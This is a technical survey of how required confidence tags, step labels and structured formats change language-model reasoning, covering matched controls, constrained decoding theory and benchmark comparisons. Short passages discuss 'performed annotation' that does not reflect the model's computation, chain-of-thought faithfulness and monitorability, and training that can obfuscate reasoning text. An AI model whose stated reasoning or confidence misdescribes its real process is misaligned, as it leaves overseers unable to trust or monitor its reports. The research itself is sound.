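# How required self-annotation affects the reasoning of language models

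## What is required of the model, and how a change in its reasoning would show

Self-annotation is text in which a language model labels its own work. The label may be a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, the kind of step the model has just written, or a reason for an action. Many developers require these labels. A grading system, for instance, can accept the marks that a cheap model gives with high confidence and send the rest to a stronger model. Safety researchers are interested in stated reasons because these may reveal a plan that the answer alone would not.

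Both uses assume that the label describes the model's reasoning and that the reasoning would have been the same without the label. Requiring labels may change the reasoning, because it changes the text the model reads and writes, and a language model does much of its reasoning through that text. The model may also produce a well-formed label that is unrelated to how it reached its answer.

### How a language model produces text

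A language model reads and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, s₁ … sₙ, it computes a probability for every candidate next token, p(sₙ₊₁ | s₁ … sₙ). The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) formally describes this loop as autoregressive decoding. The loop ends when the model produces a stop token or the sequence fills the context window, the longest input the model can take. It never revises earlier tokens. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so changing one token can change the probabilities of all later tokens.

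A single run of the model can do only a limited amount of computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the token sequence is the only information the next run receives. The sequence therefore holds the state of the process, much as scrap paper holds the intermediate figures for someone multiplying by hand. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer, lets the model spread a problem over many runs. People can also read this text as an explanation, but it can be useful as state without being a correct explanation. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), a chain of thought may be wrong or may not reflect what caused the answer, and later computation may not use it.

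Reasoning models write most of their chain of thought in a thinking stage, a separate stretch of text before the visible output. Required labels usually appear in the visible output, so a reasoning model may have nearly finished the problem before it writes the first label.

### The labels and the ways to require them

The most common label is the confidence tag, a number or word that gives the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Step labels name the type of each step, such as "recall", "calculation" or "check". An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may have to add a status label ("tests still failing") or an intent label ("deleting this file because it is a duplicate"). A reasoning field is a named slot in a structured output that the model must fill with reasoning. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords that combines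 several of these. For each clue, its models fill in eight fields of JSON (a text format that programs can read), including the type of wordplay, an explanation, a draft answer, a confidence level with a reason for it, and a final answer.

Developers can require self-annotation in three ways. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may follow badly or not at all. The second is to enforce the format, either with software that rejects any reply lacking the label or with constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a given grammar or schema. Enforcement ensures that the annotation is present, but not that it is true. The third is to reward the model during training for using the format. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) gave a model a format reward of 1 only when all the required tags were present, the software could extract the answer, and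 the confidence values were valid numbers between 0 and 1. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it can also affect answers for which nobody requests a tag.

### One question, four places for a tag

Suppose a model is asked for 23 × 17. With no annotation required, it writes that 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, adds the two, and answers 391. A developer who wants the model to include a confidence tag from 0 to 100 can put the tag in any of four places.

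| Place of the tag | Order of the text | What the tag can draw on | What the tag itself can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 85; 230; 161; 391 | the question | the working and the answer |
| Between steps | 230; 161; 60; 391 | the question and the two products | the addition and the answer |
| After the answer | 230; 161; 391; 95 | the question, the working and the answer | nothing in this answer |
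| In a separate call | 230; 161; 391; new request; 95 | the question, the working and the answer | nothing in this answer |

A tag at the start becomes input to every token of the working. A low number might make the model more likely to write out a check, and a high one less likely. The number can only be a forecast, which Finlay and colleagues write as P(c = 1 | x), the probability of a correct answer given the question x. A tag at the end can estimate P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), where z is the working and ŷ is the answer given. The extra information seems to help somewhat. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 1,800 samples in each subject area, reports that tags written after the answer were generally better calibrated than tags written before it, with modest gains that were largest in mathematics.

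A tag written between steps can affect the steps that follow. If the model has mistakenly written 23 × 7 = 151, a low confidence score right after it can prompt the model to redo the multiplication. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares models trained to write an uncertainty marker during their reasoning with models trained to give a confidence score at the end. Its measurements suggest that the marker changes the underlying computation more deeply, while the final score mostly reflects uncertainty that was already there.

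Putting the confidence tag after the answer stops the tag from affecting the answer, but the instruction to give a tag can still affect it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) puts the confidence score last in a grading task by naming its JSON field "3_Confidence", so that the score follows the mark and its justification. When a model writes the answer, 391, and then its confidence, 95, it has computed every token of the working with the instruction in its input. It may have checked more, chosen an easier method or cut the working short as a result.

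Requesting the annotation in a separate call, after the model has answered, prevents the request from affecting that answer. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses this method, asking for a confidence score in a follow-up prompt once the reasoning and answer are complete. The follow-up can still influence the model's response to the next question if it stays in the context, and if developers train the model on its scores, they may change how it reasons everywhere.

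If the model has a thinking stage, "before the answer" in the table can mean before the thinking, where the *CALIBER* format puts its opening tag, or between the thinking and the visible answer. In the second case, the model may already have written 391 in its thinking, and the tag can then have little effect on a visible answer that just copies it.

### What the requirement may do

The annotation may harm the reasoning. If the format requires the answer early, the model could produce 381 where it would have produced 391 by working freely. The annotation may instead improve the reasoning, if having to state a number leads the model to check 23 × 7. It may also change the method but not the accuracy, as when the model splits the problem into 20 × 17 and 3 × 17, then adds 340 and 51 to get the same 391. Or the model may write 95 after every answer, right or wrong, because the format requires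 a number. This last case is performed annotation, text that follows the required form but neither affects nor reports the computation behind the answer.

These outcomes can occur together. A requirement may help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, with an average effect of zero. A tag can also be empty even though the instruction to write it changed the model's reasoning.

Performed annotation is hard to establish because one must show both that the annotation does not guide the model's actions and that it contains no real information about the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests the first part. Its models stated a confidence and could then answer or abstain, with a penalty for wrong answers. Even adding a sentence that told them to base the decision on their confidence barely changed how often they abstained. The stated confidence therefore did not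 steer the decision, though it might still have reflected the model's chance of being right.

### Accuracy, computation and truth

Three questions run together easily here: whether accuracy is unchanged, whether the computation is unchanged, and whether the annotation is true.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Researchers can compare a model's accuracy in the required format with its accuracy on the same task in free form, with no format requirement. The difference is the accuracy lost to the format, which is 4 percentage points for a model that scores 82% in free form and 78% in the required format. Even when the two scores are equal, the model may have answered different questions correctly.

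A model's computation can change without a change in its accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports repeating its main experiment on eight tasks without the request for confidence. Accuracy did not change, but the internal probabilities shifted modestly in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) scored fixed answers under different prompts. Asking for a probability shifted the general level of the scores that the model gave to the answer tokens but hardly changed their ranking, which the study measures with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In one set of comparisons, the request changed AUROC by −0.002, while an instruction to give only the answer raised it by 0.135. This evidence suggests that a confidence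 request has a real but small effect, and that other wording in the same prompt can matter far more.

The test of whether an annotation is true depends on its kind. For confidence tags, the usual standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. About 80% of the answers tagged 80 should be correct, for example. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.95 contributes 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

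A model that is right 83% of the time and writes 83 after every answer has an ECE near zero, but its tag doesn't help identify the mistakes. Finlay and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a simplified version of an earlier method. Its ECE on mathematics problems was 0.023, nearly the best in the comparison, but its AUROC was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. Their own method reached an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797.

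Labels in words should be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect the process behind the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. They instead score two components of monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Neither score establishes whether the model used that reasoning, so a required step label could make the text easier to follow and still misdescribe the step.

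### The matched control

A study can attribute a change to the requirement only if it includes a matched control, a condition that differs only in lacking the requirement. In the 23 × 17 example, both conditions use the same model, question, settings and token limit, but only one includes the sentence that asks for a tag. Many comparisons don't meet this standard because a new format often changes the instructions, the order of fields and the length of the answer as well as adding the label.

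Psychologists developed the method on people, whose thinking may also change when they are asked to report it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished three levels of report: voicing thoughts already in words, putting other thoughts into words, and giving reports that need selection or inference, such as reasons. They predicted that a request changes the course of thinking only if it asks for information the person would not otherwise attend to. In a study by Karpf that they cite, 40 people thinking aloud solved as many problems as 20 silent ones but took about 50% longer. In another, by Gagné and Smith, people who had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle found shorter solutions. A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports the prediction. According to Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*,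 it found that plain thinking aloud had no effect on performance, while requests for explanations and the like improved it. Confidence ratings had mixed effects in Double and Birney (2019), *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, where 102 people took a 12-item reasoning test. Those who rated their confidence after each item averaged 7.06 and those who rated the similarity of two coloured squares averaged 6.88, a difference well within chance. But people who had predicted a high score for themselves did better with confidence ratings, and in a second experiment, with 121 people, those who had predicted a low score did worse with them. Asking how "confident" people were that the squares matched produced much the same pattern as asking about confidence in their answers. Asking how "likely" an answer was to be right had no clear effect, though the two wordings did not differ significantly.

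The prediction may not carry over to language models, because a model's stated thought is new input to everything it writes next, whereas a person can voice a thought that was already there. The design does carry over, and Chatterjee's crossword experiments are a good example. He ran 463 clues through two reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, and ran the same prompt twice to see how much results vary by chance. The two runs differed by 0.43 percentage points on Gemini and 1.51 on Claude. He then removed the confidence fields. Among clues that both versions completed, Gemini gave the same answer 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% when he repeated a prompt unchanged. For Claude, the figures were 96.8% and 96.7%. Accuracy on those clues changed by about a third of a percentage point. The comparison excludes every clue on which either version ran out of time, so it would miss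 an effect of the confidence request on how long the models think. Both models have a thinking stage, and the result may not hold for models without one.

Formatting errors can look like damaged reasoning, as they did in the same experiments. When Chatterjee deleted three opening fields that classify the clue, Claude's score dropped by 4.75 points, a statistically significant loss. But his software had counted 30 replies as failures because they had a stray comma or a missing bracket. With a more tolerant parser for every version of the prompt, the loss became a gain of 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant.

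Some studies need a further control, because a label adds tokens as well as meaning. *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes comparing a model's own reasoning text with a slightly corrupted copy and with an irrelevant text of the same length, which separates the effect of the content from the effect of the extra computation that more tokens allow. A neutral question can serve as a similar control. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that asking a model to rate its mood shifted its internal state, but that asking about the length of its last reply shifted it just as far.

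## Theory: the routes by which a format can reach the computation

A matched control can show that a requirement changed a model's answers without showing how. A format can affect the computation by five routes. First, the request is part of the model's input. Second, each label the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Third, constrained decoding changes the probabilities from which the software picks tokens. Fourth, a rigid format may leave the model too little room to work through the problem. Fifth, developers who reward the annotation in training change the model's weights. These routes have different remedies, so a better decoder, for example, cannot fix an effect of the prompt.

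### The request is already context

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) separates the influence of an instruction from that of the reasoning text. Given a question x and an instruction δ such as "think step by step", the model first samples its working c and then its answer y:

c ~ p(· | x, δ), then y ~ p(· | x, δ, c)

The symbol ~ marks a random draw from the distribution on its right. The instruction appears in both expressions, so it can change the answer directly as well as through the working. If a different instruction, δ′, requires the model to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, then y ~ p(· | x, δ′). The instruction can still affect the answer, but the justification cannot, because the model writes it later. Likewise, a confidence tag at the end of a reply cannot affect the answer, but the instruction to add one can.

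Asking for a format may change an answer because the model must then reason and produce valid structure in the same text, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) suggest in *The Format Tax*. Another possible reason is that the model associates the format with certain kinds of training text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines tokens that carry almost no information, such as punctuation followed by line breaks, but can still prompt a model to reason. It tests whether they do so because they occur alongside reasoning in the training data, by editing the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retraining it. By the same logic, a request for JSON might steer a model towards the terse records that often come in JSON, and a request for step labels might steer it towards textbook solutions, so the request could help or harm the answer.

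### Every label conditions what follows

Once the model has written a label ℓ, every later token depends on it. The probability of an answer is then an average over the labels the model might have written:

p(y | x, δ) = Σ p(ℓ | x, δ) · p(y | x, δ, ℓ), summed over all labels ℓ

Suppose a model must start its answer to 23 × 17 with a confidence tag. In 80% of runs it writes 95, and 90% of those answers are correct. In the other 20% it writes 60 and checks its working, and 98% of those answers are correct. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.98, or 91.6%. Accuracy would fall to 90% if the software always inserted 95, and rise to 98% if it always inserted 60.

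Only the tokens pass from one run to the next, so a label has the same effect on later text whether the model or the software chose it. Researchers can therefore measure that effect by swapping the label and keeping everything before it the same.

Field names work the same way. In JSON, a field's name, or key, comes before its value, and under constrained decoding the software forces the model to write the exact key. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) therefore treats the key as a form of instruction. A developer can name the same field "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", which keeps the structure identical but gives the model different text to continue from.

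A required format may also make the model continue from text it was unlikely to write. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, consider a model that would naturally reply "The answer is 14" but has to begin with a brace, a quotation mark and a field name. The answer then follows an improbable opening, which may shift the model's probabilities for the answer itself.

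### Constrained decoding changes the distribution

Under constrained decoding, the software removes the forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Let h be the text so far and t a candidate token. Let V(h, t) be 1 if at least one valid output begins with h followed by t, and 0 otherwise. Token-level masking picks t with probability

q(t | h) = p(t | h) · V(h, t) / Σ p(u | h) · V(h, u)

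where the sum runs over all candidate tokens u. This keeps the output valid, but it does not generally reproduce the model's own distribution over valid outputs, the one that would result from letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the valid replies. To sample from that distribution one token at a time, the software would need

p*(t | h) = p(t | h) · Φ(h, t) / Σ p(u | h) · Φ(h, u)

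Here Φ(h, t) is the probability that the model ends up with a valid output when it writes freely after h and t. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect replaces every Φ above zero with 1.

Suppose a format allows the step labels "recall", "calculation" and "check", but the model would most often write "recalculation", which is not on the list. Its first token is "re" with probability 0.9 and "check" with probability 0.1. After "re", it writes "calculation" with probability 0.9 and "call" with probability 0.1. A label that starts with "re" therefore has only a 0.1 chance of being valid, while one that starts with "check" is always valid.

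| First token | p | Φ | p × Φ | Exact share | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "re" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09/0.19, about 47% | 90% |
| B: "check" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10/0.19, about 53% | 10% |

Masking allows "re" because "recall" begins with it. The decoder picks "re" in 90% of runs, but it must then block "calculation" because "recalculation" is not an allowed label, so the label becomes "recall". Without masking, the model would have written "recall" in only 9% of runs, slightly less often than "check". The decoder therefore causes the error, producing a valid label that misdescribes the step.

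Park and colleagues named the task of sampling from p* "grammar-aligned decoding". In their example, a grammar accepts 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. If the model always gives both digits equal probability, each string should have a probability of 1/17. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only 00000.

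Exact sampling is intractable because Φ is a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a grammar alone, a program could save work by treating all prefixes that leave the grammar in the same state as one case. It cannot do this with a language model, because the model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing Φ exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets, even when the model's token probabilities do not depend on context. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

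Rejection sampling avoids computing Φ by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs. It is exact, but the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the probability of a valid output. That is about five in the step-label example and a million if one output in a million is valid.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), starts as masking and improves with each sample. It records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of Φ to match. In the step-label example, if the first sample is "recall", the algorithm finds that 90% of the probability after "re" leads to an invalid label. It lowers the estimate for "re" from 1 to 0.1, and the next sample follows the exact shares. With longer outputs, the estimates approach the true values only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and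 colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, argue that the estimates can be very skewed before then. Their alternative cuts a valid output at a random point, rewrites the rest under the mask, and accepts or rejects the result based on the model's probabilities for the old and new versions. The intractable sum over all valid outputs cancels out of this calculation. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate Φ, mainly from the state of the parser, the program that tracks the grammar.

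Some formats hardly need a correction. Nie and colleagues show that masking is exact at a given step if and only if Φ is the same for every allowed token. This should be nearly true of a free-text reasoning field, where almost any word can still lead to a valid ending, but it may not be for a short list of permitted labels.

A distorted distribution also need not mean lower accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, hold the prompt x and the working R fixed and assume that the correct answer y* is valid. Under masking, the probability of the correct answer becomes

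q(y* | x, R) = p(y* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step of the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so masking cannot make the correct answer less likely. In the step-label example, "check" keeps its probability of 0.1. If "check" is correct, masking does no harm compared with free writing, though exact sampling would have raised its probability to 0.53.

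The proof counts every invalid output as wrong. If a lenient grader accepted "recalculation" as "calculation", masking could turn a right label into a wrong one. The proof also assumes that the constraint does not apply to the working. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that when it does, the effect is indeterminate in general, because the constraint may exclude good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones.

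Reddy and colleagues call Z the feasible mass and use it to measure how much masking changes the next-token distribution. The change is log(1/Z) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Their "projection tax" is the expected sum of these changes over the whole output. Forcing a brace that had a probability of 0.01 adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the sum. Le uses a general inequality to show that when the tax on a field's value is T, masking that value can change the expectation of any score between 0 and 1 by at most √(T/2). A tax of 0.02 could therefore change accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, while a tax of 2 or more puts no limit on the change.

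The tax does not measure whether answers get worse. Better sampling cannot remove all of it, because even exact sampling must start with a brace if every valid output does. Reddy and colleagues instead change the context through delayed formatting, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the formatted output with the draft in its input. After a draft that contains the answer, braces and field names should be much more probable, so the mask should remove less probability.

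### Too little room for working

A format that accepts only a label and an answer leaves no room for intermediate steps. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that such a format can limit which problems a model is able to solve.

Their proof starts from a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A threshold circuit can reproduce a single run of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Each gate in such a circuit tests whether at least, or at most, a set number of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays constant however long the input is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve. If the grammar permits only finitely many outputs, the longest has some fixed number of tokens, N, so the model makes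 at most N runs. Stacking N circuits of depth C gives a circuit of depth N × C, which is still constant, so under this grammar the model can solve only problems in TC⁰.

Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links is probably outside TC⁰. This problem is among the hardest in NL, a class defined by machines whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Unless TC⁰ and NL are equal, which few theorists believe, no fixed-depth transformer that outputs only a yes or no can solve it for networks of every size.

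Banerjee and colleagues then extend the grammar so that reasoning R comes before an answer in the original grammar G. For any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, they describe a transformer that writes one token for each step. The token records the machine's state, the symbols it reads and the movements of its heads. Only finitely many combinations exist, so a simple grammar can permit them all. When the machine halts, the transformer writes the machine's answer in the required form. With room for reasoning, the format no longer prevents a transformer from solving the path problem.

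The argument assumes a fixed number of layers, deterministic decoding, and arithmetic whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It also assumes that the set of permitted outputs is finite, which matters most for self-annotation. A confidence tag from 0 to 100 followed by a multiple-choice letter satisfies this assumption, but a JSON object with a free-text reasoning field of unlimited length does not, and Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether their limit extends to infinite grammars. A thinking stage before the constrained output also lets the model write the intermediate steps that the proof rules out.

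The theorem does not establish how much accuracy a particular large model will lose. It concerns inputs of unlimited size, and a model may well compute 23 × 17 in a single run. Capping a reasoning field at 10,000 tokens makes the grammar finite, so the limit formally applies, but that is still plenty of room for most problems. The result about added room shows only that a suitable transformer exists for each Turing machine, and a trained model might use the same room badly. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is not a practical method, and their algorithm keeps only its main idea. The model writes freely until it produces a start marker, after which its output is constrained until an end marker.

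*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) argues less formally that rigid schemas harm small models most. A small model may need to write down partial results, which the schema forces into field names, quoted strings and data types chosen for software. The format also uses tokens from a limited budget. If a reply can have at most 600 tokens and the model uses 15 to label each of 20 steps, the labels take up half the limit. Ray writes answer quality as a function of reasoning resources, formatting resources and the token budget, but does not specify the function, so the argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

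*State over Tokens* points out that when training rewards only the final answer, ordinary reasoning text can take any form that helps produce it. A required step label is more constrained because it must also make sense to a reader. But a format with a reasoning field can also give the model room to reason when it would otherwise have answered immediately.

### Reward on the annotation changes the weights

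In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, developers sample a reply, compute its reward r, and move the weights in the direction

r · ∇ log p(z, a | x) = r · [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(a | x, z)]

where z is the working, a is the visible output with its label, and ∇ gives the direction that raises the probability fastest. The reward may depend only on the label, for example on whether a confidence tag is present or well calibrated. It still multiplies the term for the working, so it changes how likely the model is to reason that way again. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which rewarding only the output can change the reasoning: the model may generalise from the output to the reasoning, and training may reinforce whatever reasoning makes a rewarded output more likely.

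Training on one prompt can also change the model's predictions on other prompts, because they share the same weights. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) analyses this effect in a simple linear model, where a reward in context h′ shifts the predictions in context h in proportion to K(h, h′) = 1 + x(h) · x(h′), and x(h) is a list of numbers describing the context. The product is large when the two contexts are alike, and because of the added 1, even contexts with nothing in common affect each other. A question that requests a confidence tag is very similar to the same question without the request, so training on one should affect the other. Large networks are not linear, so the formula cannot give the size of the effect in them.

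Training might also reduce the harm a format does to reasoning. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the grammar, so the mask should have less to remove.

### What each route predicts

Lee and colleagues use two comparisons to investigate why models lose accuracy when they must follow a format. In one, they switch off constrained decoding and keep the prompt the same, so any remaining loss cannot come from constrained decoding. In the other, they delay the formatting. If the loss then disappears, structured output need not reduce accuracy, but the cause remains uncertain because the delay changes several things at once. It keeps the format request out of the first stage, puts the labels after the reasoning, makes the required tokens more probable and gives the model room to work out the answer.

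| Route | When the effect should appear | What should remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Request as context | Without constrained decoding, and even when the label follows the answer | Asking for the label in a separate call after the answer |
| Labels as input | When a label or field name comes before the answer, with an effect that depends on its wording | Putting the label after the answer |
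| Constrained decoding | Only with the mask on, and most with narrow lists of labels | Switching off the mask, sampling closer to the exact distribution, or delaying the formatting |
| Too little room | On problems that need many steps, or under a tight token limit | Delayed formatting, a thinking stage or a higher limit |
| Reward in training | Even on prompts that request no annotation | Going back to the weights from before the training |

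## Controlled comparisons of free-form and formatted answers

Published estimates of how a required format affects a model's accuracy range from large gains to losses of about 60 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether the losses come from asking for a format or from the constrained decoding that enforces it.

### The first measurements and a reply

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They compared free-form answers with JSON mode (a setting that makes a service return valid JSON), with a prompt that asks for a given schema, and with delayed formatting. Because small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's score, they averaged each result over nine prompts, which combined three task descriptions with three format descriptions. Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted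 the final answers.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, asking for answers in a JSON schema lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 76.6% to 49.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 74.7% to 48.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89% either way. JSON mode did worst on Last Letter, a task where the model joins the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score there fell from 56.7% to 1.8% because every JSON-mode reply put the answer field before the reason field, so the model answered before writing any reasoning. When formatting was delayed until after the model had answered, most models scored about the same as they did with free-form answers.

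Formats often helped with classification. In DDXPlus, a model must pick one of 49 diseases from a patient's profile. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 41.6% in free form to 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format prevents selection mistakes by narrowing the possible answers.

Some of the losses were partly due to formatting errors. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K, but about 60% of its JSON replies on that task had parsing errors. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, it scored 87.0%. Parsing errors cannot explain all of the losses, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost none and still lost 27 points. GPT-4o-mini, tested with a newer interface that enforces the schema, changed much less, losing about 3 points on GSM8K and gaining about 3 on Last Letter.

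The reply, *Say What You Mean*, came from Kurt at .txt, a company that sells structured generation. Kurt objected that the free-form and JSON prompts were not equivalent. The free-form prompt described the required response, while a JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter stated only that the model "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, a schema or the name of any tool. Kurt also scored one set of recorded free-form responses from Llama 3 8B in three ways. The share marked correct was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a looser text pattern.

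Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with new prompts. Structured answers scored slightly higher on all three, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. However, both Last Letter figures come from JSON replies, one with constrained decoding and one without, so the difference shows the effect of constrained decoding, not of asking for JSON. It also amounts to only six answers out of 150. The rerun is good evidence that poor prompts caused much of the original loss, but weak evidence that JSON improves reasoning.

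Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, argue that comparing overall scores is too coarse. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks and identified which of five causal structures best described each of 48 scenarios. The output could depend on the instruction, the format, both (in two variants) or neither. Overall scores sometimes rose with the format and sometimes fell, but in 43 scenarios the analysis found no causal effect of the format. Three of the other five also involved the wording of the instruction. The reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

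This result is a reason not to infer a cause from every difference between two scores. It does not establish that formats are harmless, because the analysis relies partly on an assumed constraint and the main result covers only one model. GPT-4o lost 12 points in a later experiment with harder problems and a longer schema.

### Separating the request from the decoder

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models (3 to 32 billion parameters), which anyone can download, and four closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for reasoning before the answer. Three of the four tasks had right answers: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The fourth, WritingBench, asks for open-ended writing, which another model graded.

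Lee and colleagues compared formatted with free-form answers for each combination of open-weight model, reasoning task and format, with constrained decoding on or off, making 144 comparisons. They used McNemar's test, which compares how many questions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, of which 72 were losses and 4 were gains. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Losses were most common in mathematics, occurring in 40 of 48 comparisons, while only 7 of the 48 comparisons on GPQA were significant in either direction.

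Requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding with the same prompt lowered them by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations with a significant loss or gain, the change was already present without constrained decoding. Putting the full grammar or worked examples in the prompt did not close the gap. A better decoder could therefore recover, on average, only the 1.6 points lost to enforcement.

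The formatted reply was also shorter than the free-form one in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free form became wrong in the required format, and the share passed 40% where the length had changed most. This is consistent with the format cutting the models' reasoning short. But each model answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, so some answers would also have changed between two free-form runs. Hard questions may also produce both unusual lengths and unstable answers.

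Asking for a format in the prompt, without constrained decoding, did not lower the average scores of three newer closed models on the reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. With constrained decoding, GPT-5.4 nano kept its accuracy in mathematics when the format was JSON but lost 59 points when it was XML. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and some contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON.

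When a format raised accuracy, the reason depended on the model. In 16% of its free-form replies to ZebraLogic, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed with almost no reasoning, and requiring text in a reasoning field prevented this. Excluding those replies removed three of the model's four gains. Nemotron 3 Nano often started its free-form replies by filling in a table of answers too early, while JSON made it reason in order first. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4 to 13 points on the same puzzles. Lee and colleagues read 100 of these improved answers from each model and found that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. A required field can therefore improve reasoning when a model would otherwise skip it or do it in a bad order.

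Writing also got worse when the prompt asked for LaTeX, with the quality score of Qwen3 8B falling by 13.7 points from 51.5. Because the markup itself might have lowered the score, Lee and colleagues removed it and graded the text again, but the loss was still 10.1 points.

### Delayed formatting and thinking

Delayed formatting recovered most of the loss in reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' version, the model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and a second call asks it to convert the answer. Compared with formatting in one step, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened them in 2. It used about twice as many tokens.

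However, the second call must do more than copy the answer. Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher on GPQA after conversion than in free form, so the model may have revised some answers or stated them more clearly. The recovery in this experiment therefore combines the benefits of reasoning without a format and of having a second attempt.

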